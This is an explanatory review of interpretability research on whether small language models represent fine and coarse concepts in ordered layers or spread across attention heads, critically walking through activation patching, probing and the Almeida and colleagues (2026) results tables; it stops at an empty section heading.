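# Whether language models store coarse and fine concepts in ordered layers or spread them across attention heads

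## The question, and how patching tries to answer it

A conceptual hierarchy is a tree of is-a relations, such as "tea is a beverage" and "a beverage is a kind of food". In each pair the broader term is the hypernym and the narrower one is the hyponym, so "beverage" is a hypernym of "tea" and a hyponym of "food". Concepts near the top of the tree, such as food, are coarse, and those near the bottom, such as tea, are fine. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, learn enough of these relations to complete "Tea is a kind of" sensibly. How they arrange the levels internally is an open question with at least three candidate answers.

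The levels might sit at different depths. Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Tea could take shape in an early layer and food in a later one, or the reverse. Alternatively, a model might spread each concept over many attention heads, the parallel units inside a layer that copy information from earlier words to later ones, so that no single head holds "tea" or "food". Or all three concepts might be present in the same layers and differ only in direction, like two arrows drawn from the same point. These answers can overlap. A model could spread every concept over dozens of heads and still have most of the heads for tea in earlier layers than most of the heads for food.

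Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) ran the main direct test in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*. In six models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, they report that fine concepts come before coarse ones at the level of whole layers, but that results are inconsistent at the level of heads. They used activation patching, and how much this method can establish about storage depends on what it measures.

Researchers usually take their hierarchies from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by relations such as is-a. Its trees sometimes differ from the ones a speaker would draw. Almeida and colleagues found "yolk" and "repast" directly under "food", so they had a language model, Grok-3, rearrange nouns from WordNet into more familiar trees, in which "dish" comes under "food".

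### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector then runs through all the layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, write one layer's step as

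h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Because every step is an addition, h(ℓ) equals the initial vector plus everything that layers 1 to ℓ have contributed. What layer 5 adds is still part of the sum at layer 15, unless some layer in between cancels it. So the statement that a concept is "in layer 15" is ambiguous from the start: layer 15 may have produced it or merely inherited it.

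Attention heads move information between positions. According to Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues' *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head scores the current position and all earlier ones by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position scored. It then sums the value vectors from those positions, weighted by the scores, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The scores determine how much the head copies from each position, and the value vectors are the content it copies. In "The color of a cherry is", a head at "is" may put most of its weight on "cherry" and copy some of the information there. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one raw score for each possible next token, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities.

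Many recent models use grouped-query attention, which divides the heads in a layer into groups. Each head has its own queries, but the heads in a group share one set of keys and values (*GQA*, 2023). In one Llama-3-based model covered in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), each layer has 32 heads and eight sets of keys and values, so changing one value vector affects four heads at once.

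The third candidate answer rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in the space of activations (the model's internal vectors). On this picture, as Barez and colleagues set it out, an activation is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by a strength that depends on the input:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

The residual stream at the word "tea" could then contain a tea component, a beverage component and a food component in the same layer. An experiment that replaces the whole vector changes all three at once, so it cannot separate their effects. The survey treats the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings, because steering along single directions often works but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

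### Activation patching, with turmeric and a cherry

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run and measures what happens to the output. Almeida and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. The source prompt is "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and the target prompt is "The color of a cherry is". The experiment needs three runs:

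1. In the source run, the model processes the turmeric sentence, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at "turmeric" after each layer.
2. In the original run, the model processes the cherry sentence undisturbed, and the experimenter notes the logit of "yellow" as the next token.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the cherry sentence again, but at one chosen layer the experimenter overwrites the vector at "cherry" with the saved vector for "turmeric" from that layer. The remaining layers compute as usual, and the experimenter notes the logit of "yellow" once more.

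The difference is the indirect effect of that layer:

effect(ℓ) = logit of "yellow" in the patched run at layer ℓ − logit of "yellow" in the original run

The name comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of how a cause acts through intermediate steps. The input stays fixed at the cherry sentence, and only the intermediate step, the vector at "cherry", changes. The experimenter repeats the third run for every layer to measure how the effect varies with depth. The procedure for heads is the same, except that the experimenter replaces only a single head's value vector at the noun. If "turmeric" spans several tokens, Almeida and colleagues average the tokens' vectors and use the average to replace the vector at each token of the target noun.

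As a hypothetical example, suppose that in the original run "yellow" has a logit of 9.0 and "red" has a logit of 14.0. A patch at layer 8 raises "yellow" to 13.5, an effect of 4.5, while a patch at layer 25 raises it only to 9.2, an effect of 0.2. Layer 8 then counts as a far better location for the concept than layer 25. But the effect measures only the change in the logit for "yellow", so it can be large even when the model's answer stays the same. If "red" still has a logit of 13.8 after the patch at layer 8, the model still answers "red".

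The effect may fall between the two layers even if the turmeric vector still contains the colour at layer 25. The model computes its next token at "is", one position after the patched vector, so the patch can affect the output only if heads above the patched layer copy something from "cherry" to a later position. Once the heads have finished that copying, patching the noun's vector doesn't change the output, whatever the vector contains.

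The source sentence also includes the word "yellow". By the time the model reaches "turmeric", its attention heads may have copied the colour from a few words earlier, so the saved vector may carry "yellow" as a recent word, as a fact the model learned about turmeric, or as both. Almeida and colleagues deliberately design the source prompt so that the noun's hidden state contains "the meaning and context of the concept". A rise in "yellow" could therefore come from the concept, the sentence that introduced it, or both.

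Stricter designs keep the two prompts nearly identical. Almeida and colleagues cite the symmetric token replacement of Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, where one prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the other changes only the landmark, to "The Colosseum". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that would work the same for any landmark. The turmeric and cherry sentences differ not only in their nouns but also in length, grammar and purpose, and the transplanted vector can carry traces of all these differences.

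The choice of score matters too. Zhang and Nanda recommend the gap between two answers, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Almeida and colleagues score only the token "yellow", so a patch that raised the logits of all colour words equally would show an effect that the two-answer score would not. Zhang and Nanda also found that the method used to disturb a prompt can change where a fact seems to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, an early model from OpenAI, adding random noise to the subject of a sentence produced a clear peak of MLP effects around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped the subject for a similar one.

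A positive effect shows that the transplanted vector is sufficient to push the cherry sentence towards "yellow", but not that it is necessary. Testing necessity calls for the reverse experiment, in which one damages a working run and sees what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two experiments can disagree. If component C responds only when both A and B supply the right signal, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, but damaging A alone breaks the behaviour. If C instead needs only one of the two, restoring either works and damaging either alone does no harm. A null result is therefore hard to interpret. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but restoring A in the first circuit has no effect even though A carries half of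 what C needs.

The size of a patching effect also doesn't depend on the patched component alone. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) rederive the effect from mediation analysis and find that it combines the component's own contribution with interactions, which are how much that contribution depends on the state of other components. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, these interactions caused patching to miss some components and overstate the contributions of others.

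### Three meanings of "stored"

Claims about where a model stores a concept conflate three things. A concept can be in the weights, the numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every prompt. It can be present in an activation, meaning that the vector at some layer and position carries information about it for a given prompt. And later computation can use that information, so that changing it would change the output. The three can hold at different layers in a single run. For example, the weights of layer 4 might supply turmeric's colour, heads in layer 12 might copy it to a later position, and the colour might still be present at "turmeric" in layer 20, though no later computation uses it there.

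Probing tests whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. As *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, researchers run a trained model on many examples, collect its activations at some layer, and train a separate, usually simple classifier (the probe) to predict a property from them. For example, one could train a probe on the vectors of several hundred nouns to separate beverages from other foods. High accuracy means that the vectors contain the distinction, provided that the probe has not memorised its examples. Researchers check for memorisation by training the same probe on shuffled labels and seeing how much worse it does. A deeper limit, Belinkov notes, is that probing shows correlation rather than causation. The model only supplies the vectors, so the probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the distinction.

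The features a probe reads can differ widely from the ones the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into thousands of component features, then ranked these by the weight the probe gave them and separately by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features. Removing shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. This is one probe in one model, and truthfulness is not a level in a hierarchy, but the same gap could exist for any concept.

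Probing and patching can identify different layers as the place where a concept is stored, as one result from image models shows. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in pictures. In the final layer, probes recovered the count very well from the positions of the objects, yet patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer, although probes recovered little of the count there.

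Patching tests whether the model uses information in an activation. If the turmeric vector raises the logit of "yellow", then later computation depends on something in that vector. Philosophical accounts of representation also distinguish carrying information from using it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) lists three conditions for saying that an activation represents a feature: the activation carries information about the feature, the system uses the information for its task, and the system can get the feature wrong. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition, and an intervention that damages performance is evidence for the second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Harding's criteria, which also require that the system use the information.

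However, a model can use a feature without depending on it to get the right answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. Removing a feature that responded to one particular name lowered that name's score, so the model did use the feature. But with fifteen such features removed at once, the model still chose correctly on 98 percent of the prompts.

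Neither method tests the weights directly. An activation in layer 10 already contains the results of layers 1 to 9, so a patch there transfers all of those results together. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weight Patching* that activation evidence in general has this problem, because a component can look decisive when it only gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers. They swapped weights instead, using a base model and a version of it further trained to follow instructions. They moved the trained model's weights into the base model one component at a time and measured how much of the trained behaviour's internal signature this restored. The results pointed to early components as the likely sources, attention heads in the middle layers as collectors and routers, and later components as the ones that carried out the instruction. The method needs two models that differ in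 the ability under study, and such a pair is hard to find for a concept like tea, which any base model has already learned.

The distinction matters in practice because editing, monitoring and removing a concept each require a different kind of storage. Editing changes weights, and patching may be a poor guide to which ones to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tried to overwrite 652 facts in the model GPT-J. They found that the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and that a form of patching meant to locate each fact explained only another 0.1 percentage points. Monitoring requires only that the concept be present, as long as what the monitor detects matches what the model does. Removal is the most demanding because it must eliminate every copy the model can use, so a concept with copies in forty heads would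 survive the loss of one.

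## The case that fine concepts come in earlier layers than coarse ones

The word "tea" in a sentence gives a model the fine concept, but the model has to infer the coarser ones. If it does so layer by layer, finer concepts should come first. Almeida and colleagues tested this by assigning each concept a single depth, its centre of gravity, and comparing each coarser concept (hypernym) with the finer concepts under it (hyponyms). Across three categories of concept and six models, the hyponym came first in 66 percent of comparisons on average.

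### How a concept gets a depth

The concepts cover animals, food and trees. For food, Almeida and colleagues gave Grok-3 a file of 300 nouns and asked it to sort them into nested lists. Each list's entries are one level more specific than its heading. The entries had to come from the file, but Grok-3 could take headings from anywhere in WordNet. The three categories contain 241 concepts in 30 sub-hierarchies, each with one hypernym and its direct hyponyms.

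Grok-3 then wrote 892 source prompts and paired them with target prompts about something else. In one example from its instructions, the source sentence defines an omelette as a dish of fried scrambled eggs, and the target sentence prompts for the colour of an apple. A successful patch pushes the answer towards "yellow". Unlike the turmeric sentence, this source never mentions the colour, so "yellow" would have to come from information about omelettes stored in the model. Almeida and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses that they relied on a single annotator and that a language model built much of the dataset.

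They ran the prompts through Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B from Google, Mistral-7B-v0.1 from Mistral, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B from Alibaba. The number before the B gives the size in billions of parameters. They used only small models because their computing power was limited.

Patching a noun at every layer produces one indirect effect per layer. Almeida and colleagues reduce this list to a single number in four steps:

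1. Keep the five layers with the largest effects.
2. Turn the five effects into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax function: w(ℓ) = exp(effect(ℓ)) / sum of exp(effect) over the five layers.
3. Multiply each layer's number by its weight and add up the results. The sum is the noun's centre of gravity.
4. Average the centres of gravity of all the nouns that belong to the concept.

Suppose that the five largest effects for a noun are 4.0 at layer 6, 3.5 at layer 7, 3.0 at layer 5, 2.5 at layer 8 and 2.0 at layer 9. The softmax weights are then about 0.429, 0.260, 0.158, 0.096 and 0.058, and the centre of gravity is

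6 × 0.429 + 7 × 0.260 + 5 × 0.158 + 8 × 0.096 + 9 × 0.058 ≈ 6.5

A layer's weight grows exponentially with its effect, so each additional logit multiplies the weight by about 2.7. Here the effects are close together, so all five layers contribute to the centre of gravity. If one layer's effect were four logits larger than each of the other four, that layer would have 93 percent of the weight, and the centre of gravity would be almost exactly at that layer.

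The fourth step affects how to interpret the result. Grok-3's instructions call for one source prompt for every noun in a concept's list, so "dish" would get its depth from nouns such as "omelette". If three dishes had centres of gravity of 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5, the depth of "dish" would be 7.5. If "food" came out at 8.2, the difference between hypernym and hyponym would be 0.7 layers, and "dish" would count as coming first. The two depths come from separate runs with separate nouns, so the study doesn't track a model moving from tea to beverage to food within one sentence.

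### Eighteen comparisons

Six models and three categories give 18 sets of hypernym-hyponym pairs. For each set, Almeida and colleagues calculated the percentage of pairs in which the hyponym had the smaller centre of gravity. They then ran two statistical tests, each of which gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if there were no order.

The binomial test uses only which member of each pair comes first. The published percentages are consistent with 49 pairs for food and 45 for trees in every model, and more than 100 for animals. In Llama-2-7B, the hyponym came first in 71.4 percent of the food pairs, or 35 of 49. The p-value is 0.002 because a fair coin tossed 49 times has about a 0.2 percent chance of landing heads at least 35 times.

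The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also accounts for the size of the gaps. It subtracts the hyponym's centre of gravity from the hypernym's, ranks the differences by absolute size, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. A hyponym that comes six layers earlier than its hypernym therefore counts for more than one that comes half a layer later.

Both tests measure only the evidence that fine concepts come earlier, so a p-value close to 1 points to the opposite order. Each percentage in the table is the share of pairs in which the hyponym came first, followed in brackets by the Wilcoxon and binomial p-values.

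| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62.0% (0.004; 0.003) | 71.4% (0.014; 0.002) | 22.2% (0.999; 0.999) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 52.8% (0.004; 0.278) | 67.3% (0.003; 0.010) | 57.8% (0.042; 0.185) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.9% (<0.001; <0.001) | 73.5% (0.001; 0.001) | 88.9% (<0.001; <0.001) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.0% (0.004; 0.040) | 77.6% (<0.001; <0.001) | 77.8% (<0.001; <0.001) |
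| Gemma-2-2B | 74.0% (<0.001; <0.001) | 75.5% (<0.001; <0.001) | 75.6% (<0.001; <0.001) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 50.4% (0.102; 0.499) | 63.3% (0.006; 0.004) | 68.9% (<0.001; 0.008) |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the Wilcoxon test is significant in 16 of the 18 cases and the binomial test in 14. (One entry looks like a slip. For food in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 63.3 percent means 31 of 49 pairs, and the binomial p-value should then be about 0.04 instead of 0.004. It is below the threshold either way.)

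Food gives the most consistent evidence. In all six models, the finer concept comes in an earlier layer in 63 to 78 percent of food pairs, and all six pass both tests. The share for animals ranges from 50.4 percent, which is about chance, to 74.0 percent, and the share for trees ranges from 22.2 percent in Llama-2-7B to 88.9 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

Almeida and colleagues' main claim is that fine concepts precede coarse ones 61 to 78 percent of the time, with p < 0.01. Twelve of the 18 percentages in their table fall in that range. Four others are between 50 and 58 percent, and the remaining two are the highest and lowest percentages for trees. The result for food in Llama-2-7B is inside the range, but its Wilcoxon p-value is 0.014, which is above the stated threshold. Their abstract uses the phrase "moderate indication", which is a fair description of these results.

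The two tests give different results for animals and trees in Mistral. Only 52.8 percent of animal hyponyms came first, about what chance would give, yet the Wilcoxon p-value is 0.004. This can happen when the hyponyms that come earlier do so by wider margins than those that come later. The animal result is then evidence that hyponyms come earlier on average, but hardly any evidence that they do so consistently from pair to pair.

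The order reverses for trees in Llama-2-7B. The hyponym came first in only 10 of 45 pairs, and a test for coarse before fine would have been clearly significant. Almeida and colleagues suggest that trees are an outlier because their hierarchy is flatter than the other two, without broad groups such as birds and fish or dishes and vegetables. But the trees were the same for all six models, and four of those models produced some of the strongest results in the table. A flat hierarchy may add noise, but it can't by itself explain why Llama-2-7B reverses an order that Gemma-2-9B shows in 40 of 45 pairs. Almeida and colleagues conclude that the arrangement depends on the model and the category.

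They also offer reasons why a hyponym might come after its hypernym. A model may store a concept in several layers, which would blur the concept's centre of gravity. The two concepts may be almost equally specific, or their words may have appeared in different contexts in the training data. Word frequency may also matter. Or the model may treat the two concepts as unrelated, in which case both orders are equally likely. This last explanation fits the animal results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B as well as any, since 66 of 131 pairs were in the expected order.

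### Would a different number of layers change the result?

The choice of five layers in the first step is arbitrary, so Almeida and colleagues recalculated the centres of gravity with the top one, three, seven and ten layers and with all layers. They compared each version with the original by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the concepts identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They did this first on a fifth of the concepts and then on the rest.

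With three, seven or ten layers, the correlations are above 0.9 in almost every case. The main exception is trees in Llama-2-7B, at 0.64 to 0.72, and food is slightly below 0.9 once in each Gemma model (0.876 and 0.890). Almeida and colleagues conclude that five layers is a robust choice.

Much of this agreement follows from the softmax weights, however. In the worked example, if the sixth and seventh layers had effects of 1.5 and 1.0, together they would get only about 5 percent of the weight, so adding them could barely move the centre of gravity. Using all layers is a harder test, because many small weights can add up. In that test, the correlations range from 0.94 for animals in Llama-2-7B down to 0.56 for trees in Gemma-2-2B and 0.42 for trees in Llama-2-7B. Trees in Gemma-2-2B are one of the strong results in the table, but their ranking by depth depends a good deal on how many layers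 enter the average. The check also compares rankings of concepts, not the percentages themselves. A concept can keep roughly the same rank among 45 others and still change places with its own hypernym if the two lie close together.

### Earlier evidence that abstraction comes with depth

Almeida and colleagues see their result as further evidence that complex content emerges in later layers. The idea predates the current generation of models. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) studied BERT, a Google model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of from left to right. They trained probes on eight labelling tasks, including identifying parts of speech, which words depend on which, who did what to whom (semantic roles), and which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

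Each probe could draw on all layers at once and learned how much weight to give to each. Tenney and colleagues summed up the weights s(ℓ) as a centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = sum over all layers of ℓ × s(ℓ)

The layer metric for concepts has the same form, but its weights come from patching effects instead of a trained probe. In the 24-layer BERT-large, parts of speech had the earliest centre of gravity, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. A second measure, based on how much the probe improved with each additional layer, gave the same order.

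The two measures gave the same order but different depths. The second measure showed most examples being resolved in layers 1 to 7, while the probes put most of their weight on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the lower range to easy examples that a probe can label from shallow statistics. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across nearly the whole network. The order held only on average. In a sentence about a player who "smoked Toronto" in the playoffs, the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation (the team) only after identifying it as the thing being smoked.

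All of this evidence concerns grammar and sentence structure, and none of the eight tasks compares a hypernym with its hyponym. The closest is entity labelling, where coarse categories may instead come before fine ones. BERT resolved many entities in the first layer, but its labelling kept improving in higher layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the later improvement may reflect finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or a political territory.

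Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, extended the idea from syntax to task difficulty. They used nine sets of yes-or-no questions about facts, emotions and reasoning to train a separate probe on each layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families. For statements about which country a city is in, accuracy rose sharply in the lower layers and came close to perfect. For StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated reasoning steps, the probes did not reliably exceed 70 percent accuracy at any layer. Jin and colleagues conclude that models acquire simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deeper layers.

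Their evidence that complex tasks need deeper layers is partly circular, because they classify tasks as easy or complex based on where the probes' accuracy rises. They also measured difficulty by asking three models the questions directly, and average accuracy ranged from 59 percent on coin-flip puzzles to 94 percent on film reviews. But the final classification doesn't follow these scores. CommonClaim, a set of common-knowledge statements, was the second hardest by direct questioning, at 65 percent, yet they count it as easy because the probes' accuracy levelled off in the shallow layers. They count Counterfact, at 71 percent, as complex because the probes' accuracy rose slowly and needed deeper layers.

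The city statements and Counterfact also show that complexity is very different from height in a hierarchy. Both include claims about where places are, and Jin and colleagues give the same example, that Tokyo is in Japan, for both. Neither set is more abstract, yet only one reaches high accuracy in early layers. Within a model family, accuracy tended to level off at proportionally earlier layers in larger models, which suggests that depth depends on how hard the task is for a particular model.

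*Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* (Bogdan, 2025) offers a closer parallel because one of the two models it studies is Llama-3.2-3B, which Almeida and colleagues also used. Bogdan fed the model very short texts and trained classifiers on each of its 28 layers. The simplest task was predicting features of a single object, such as whether "an apple" is edible. Other tasks involved predicting whether two things go together, such as a church and an organ, or whether an animal would eat a certain food. The hardest was recognising valid analogies between four objects, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken".

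Accuracy for single objects peaked in layers 2 to 7, for relations between two objects in layers 8 to 12, and for analogies in layers 10 to 15. This is good evidence that, in this model, content that combines more elements becomes readable in later layers. The gap between single objects and relations is large, but the ranges for relations and analogies overlap.

When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the short text and read the activations at the last filler word, the original information, such as whether a church and an organ are related, was still there but peaked in deeper layers. The filler doesn't make that relation more abstract, so a later peak can reflect distance in the text as well as abstraction. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, declined, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. Bogdan suggests that larger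 models may contain two parallel hierarchies, one for local meaning and one for the wider context, but calls this speculation. A single average depth would misrepresent the two-peak pattern, because equal peaks at layers 14 and 29 would average out at about 21, where the signal is weaker. All six models in the concept study are far smaller, so the study can't show whether the same order holds in a 70B model.

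Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, add causal evidence from Gemma-2-2B, another of the six. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of features with only a few active at a time, and grouped features that switched on together across layers. One group might stand for China and another for the relation "capital city of". When they switched off the China group and strengthened the Nigeria group, the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. Steering between countries this way succeeded in 96 percent of cases.

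The groups for concepts began early. Eight of the ten countries had features from the first layer, as did all the words and verbs that Deng and colleagues tested. Most groups for relations lay in the last quarter to half of the network. This fits the view that a model processes concrete things before abstract ones. But things and relations are not two levels of one hierarchy. "Capital city of" is an operation that the model applies to China, not a broader category that includes China.

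### Is a coarser concept a more complex one?

The studies of depth support the ordered-layers view only if coarser concepts resemble coreference, reasoning questions, analogies or relations in the relevant way. They are similar in that a category such as "food" covers many different things and leaves out what distinguishes them. But they are also simpler, because recognising turmeric as food takes less information than recognising it as a particular yellow spice, and "food" is a common word that a model can read directly from the input.

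Deng and colleagues illustrate the second point with a small experiment on an actual taxonomy. They asked Gemma-2-2B for the class, order and family of 26 animals, three levels of biological classification from broad to narrow. The features for an animal's class were generally a subset of those for its order, which were in turn a subset of those for its family, so more specific categories involved more features. They left the experiment out of their main results because the model often got the classification wrong. The overlap also doesn't show which features come in earlier layers. Still, if a coarse category uses only some of the features of a finer one, there is no obvious reason why a model should need more layers to reach the coarse one.

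Two studies from 2026 test relations of meaning more directly. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations, including dog–animal (hypernymy) and dog–beagle (hyponymy), and trained probes to tell the relations apart in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The layers with the highest accuracy followed no consistent order across the relations. The average depth, weighted by accuracy, was close to the middle of the network for every relation and model. This average is weak evidence, because accuracy changed only slightly from layer to layer, and an average with nearly equal weights always falls near the middle. The probes also identify the relation between two words and don't show whether "dog" becomes readable before or after "animal", so the lack of an order among relations doesn't contradict an order between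 fine and coarse concepts.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied concepts at different levels, in chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. For each step up a chain, they learned a separate linear map between the vectors for the child and the parent, and they could often identify the right parent of an entity that was not in the training data. To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, they changed the child's vector at every layer at once. This changed the predicted parent of Paris from France to Germany, which shows that the direction matters somewhere in the network, but not at what depth.

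## The case that concepts are spread across attention heads

Replacing the whole residual stream at a noun can show how deep in the model a concept matters, but not which parts of a layer carry it. Almeida and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment one attention head at a time. In some models and categories the finer concepts came first again, but in others the coarser concepts came first just as clearly. They conclude that models store a concept across several heads instead of within one.

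### Patching a single head

The experimenter uses the same prompts as in the layer experiment but replaces only one head's value vector at "cherry" with that head's value vector at "turmeric". This changes what the head copies from that position, but not how much. The experimenter repeats this for each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32 heads), measuring the effect on the logit of "yellow" each time.

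Almeida and colleagues turn these effects into a centre of gravity in four steps:

1. For each prompt, find the median and the standard deviation σ of the heads' effects.
2. Count a head as storing the noun if its effect is larger than the median + 3σ.
3. Count how many such heads each layer contains, n(ℓ).
4. Turn the counts into weights with the softmax function, w(ℓ) = exp(n(ℓ)) / sum of exp(n), and use them to average the layer numbers.

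As a hypothetical example, suppose that three heads pass the threshold in layer 10, two in layer 14 and one in layer 20. Counting only these three layers, the weights are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the centre of gravity is

10 × 0.665 + 14 × 0.245 + 20 × 0.090 ≈ 11.9

The weights here depend only on how many heads pass the threshold, whereas the layer metric's weights depend on how large the effects are. A head that barely exceeds the threshold therefore counts as much as one with ten times the effect, and each additional head that passes multiplies its layer's weight by about 2.7.

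The threshold is also relative to the effects of the other heads on the same prompt. Suppose that 100 of 1,024 heads each raise "yellow" by 0.10 and the rest do nothing. The standard deviation is then about 0.030 and the threshold about 0.089, so all 100 heads pass. If 200 heads had the same effect, the threshold would rise to about 0.119 and none would pass, although together they might do twice as much. So the metric can detect a concept that sits in one head or a few dozen, but not one spread evenly over a fifth of the model's heads.

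### The order changes from case to case

The table has the same format as the one for layers, and p-values close to 1 again point to coarse concepts coming first.

| Model | Animals | Food | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 66.0% (<0.001; <0.001) | 71.4% (<0.001; 0.002) | 48.9% (0.381; 0.617) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 79.8% (<0.001; <0.001) | 54.2% (0.063; 0.333) | 0.0% (1.000; 1.000) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% (0.181; 0.136) | 38.8% (0.988; 0.957) | 31.1% (1.000; 1.000) |
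| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% (<0.001; <0.001) | 75.5% (<0.001; <0.001) | 36.1% (0.993; 0.967) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.4% (<0.001; <0.001) | 22.4% (0.999; 0.999) | 44.4% (0.292; 0.814) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 20.6% (0.999; 0.999) | 28.6% (0.999; 0.999) | 42.2% (0.770; 0.884) |

Six of the 18 cases are significantly fine-first on both tests. Seven lean as strongly toward coarse-first, with both p-values above 0.95, and the other five show neither order. The 18 percentages average 48, compared with 66 for whole layers.

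The average is near 50 percent, but the individual cases don't look like noise. If a coin toss had decided every pair, about one case in 18 would have a p-value below 0.05 and about one would have a p-value above 0.95. Instead, most cases show a clear order, which differs between models and categories. Gemma-2-2B puts the finer concept first in 79 percent of animal pairs but only 22 percent of food pairs, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B does so in 21 percent of animal pairs.

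The share of zero for trees in Mistral is better read as missing data than as the most extreme reversal in the table. That leaves six reversals. A one-sided binomial test always gives a p-value of 1 when there are no successes, whether there were 45 pairs or two. Almeida and colleagues report elsewhere that too few heads passed the threshold in this case to check its robustness, which they attribute to patching heads one at a time. Smaller gaps probably affect other cases too. The figures for trees in Llama-3.2-3B fit 13 of 36 pairs, although the layer experiment had 45, so some concepts may have had no qualifying head.

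Almeida and colleagues' description of their results differs somewhat from their table. They write that the two Llama models show evidence of an order similar to the one at the layer level, and that the other four show no sign of one. But the table also has significant results for animals in Mistral and Gemma-2-2B, and these are its two highest percentages. The Llama models differ in that food is significant as well. Neither has a fine-first order for trees, and in Llama-3.2-3B that order is reversed.

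The order across heads also doesn't reliably match the order across layers, even within a single model and category. Of the seven cases where heads lean towards coarse-first, six were significantly fine-first for whole layers on the Wilcoxon test. For trees in Gemma-2-9B, the fine-first share falls from 89 percent for layers to 31 percent for heads, while for animals in Mistral it rises from 53 to 80 percent.

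Some of this disagreement could come from the choice of three standard deviations. Almeida and colleagues recalculated the head centres with thresholds of 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4 standard deviations and compared the resulting rankings of concepts with the original ones by Spearman's correlation. They consider the metric robust because the correlations for 2.5 and 3.5 are above 0.7, with trees in Mistral as the only exception. Their own table has three more exceptions:

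- trees in Llama-2-7B, at 0.674 and 0.663
- food in Llama-3.2-3B, at 0.659 for the lower threshold
- trees in Gemma-2-2B, at 0.615 for the lower threshold

The standard is also looser than the one for layers, which was a correlation above 0.9. With a threshold of 2, the correlation for food in Llama-3.2-3B, one of the six cases that support a fine-first order, falls to 0.556. The head centres therefore depend more on an arbitrary setting than the layer centres do, although most of the rankings hold when that setting changes slightly.

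### Comparing the heads with their layers

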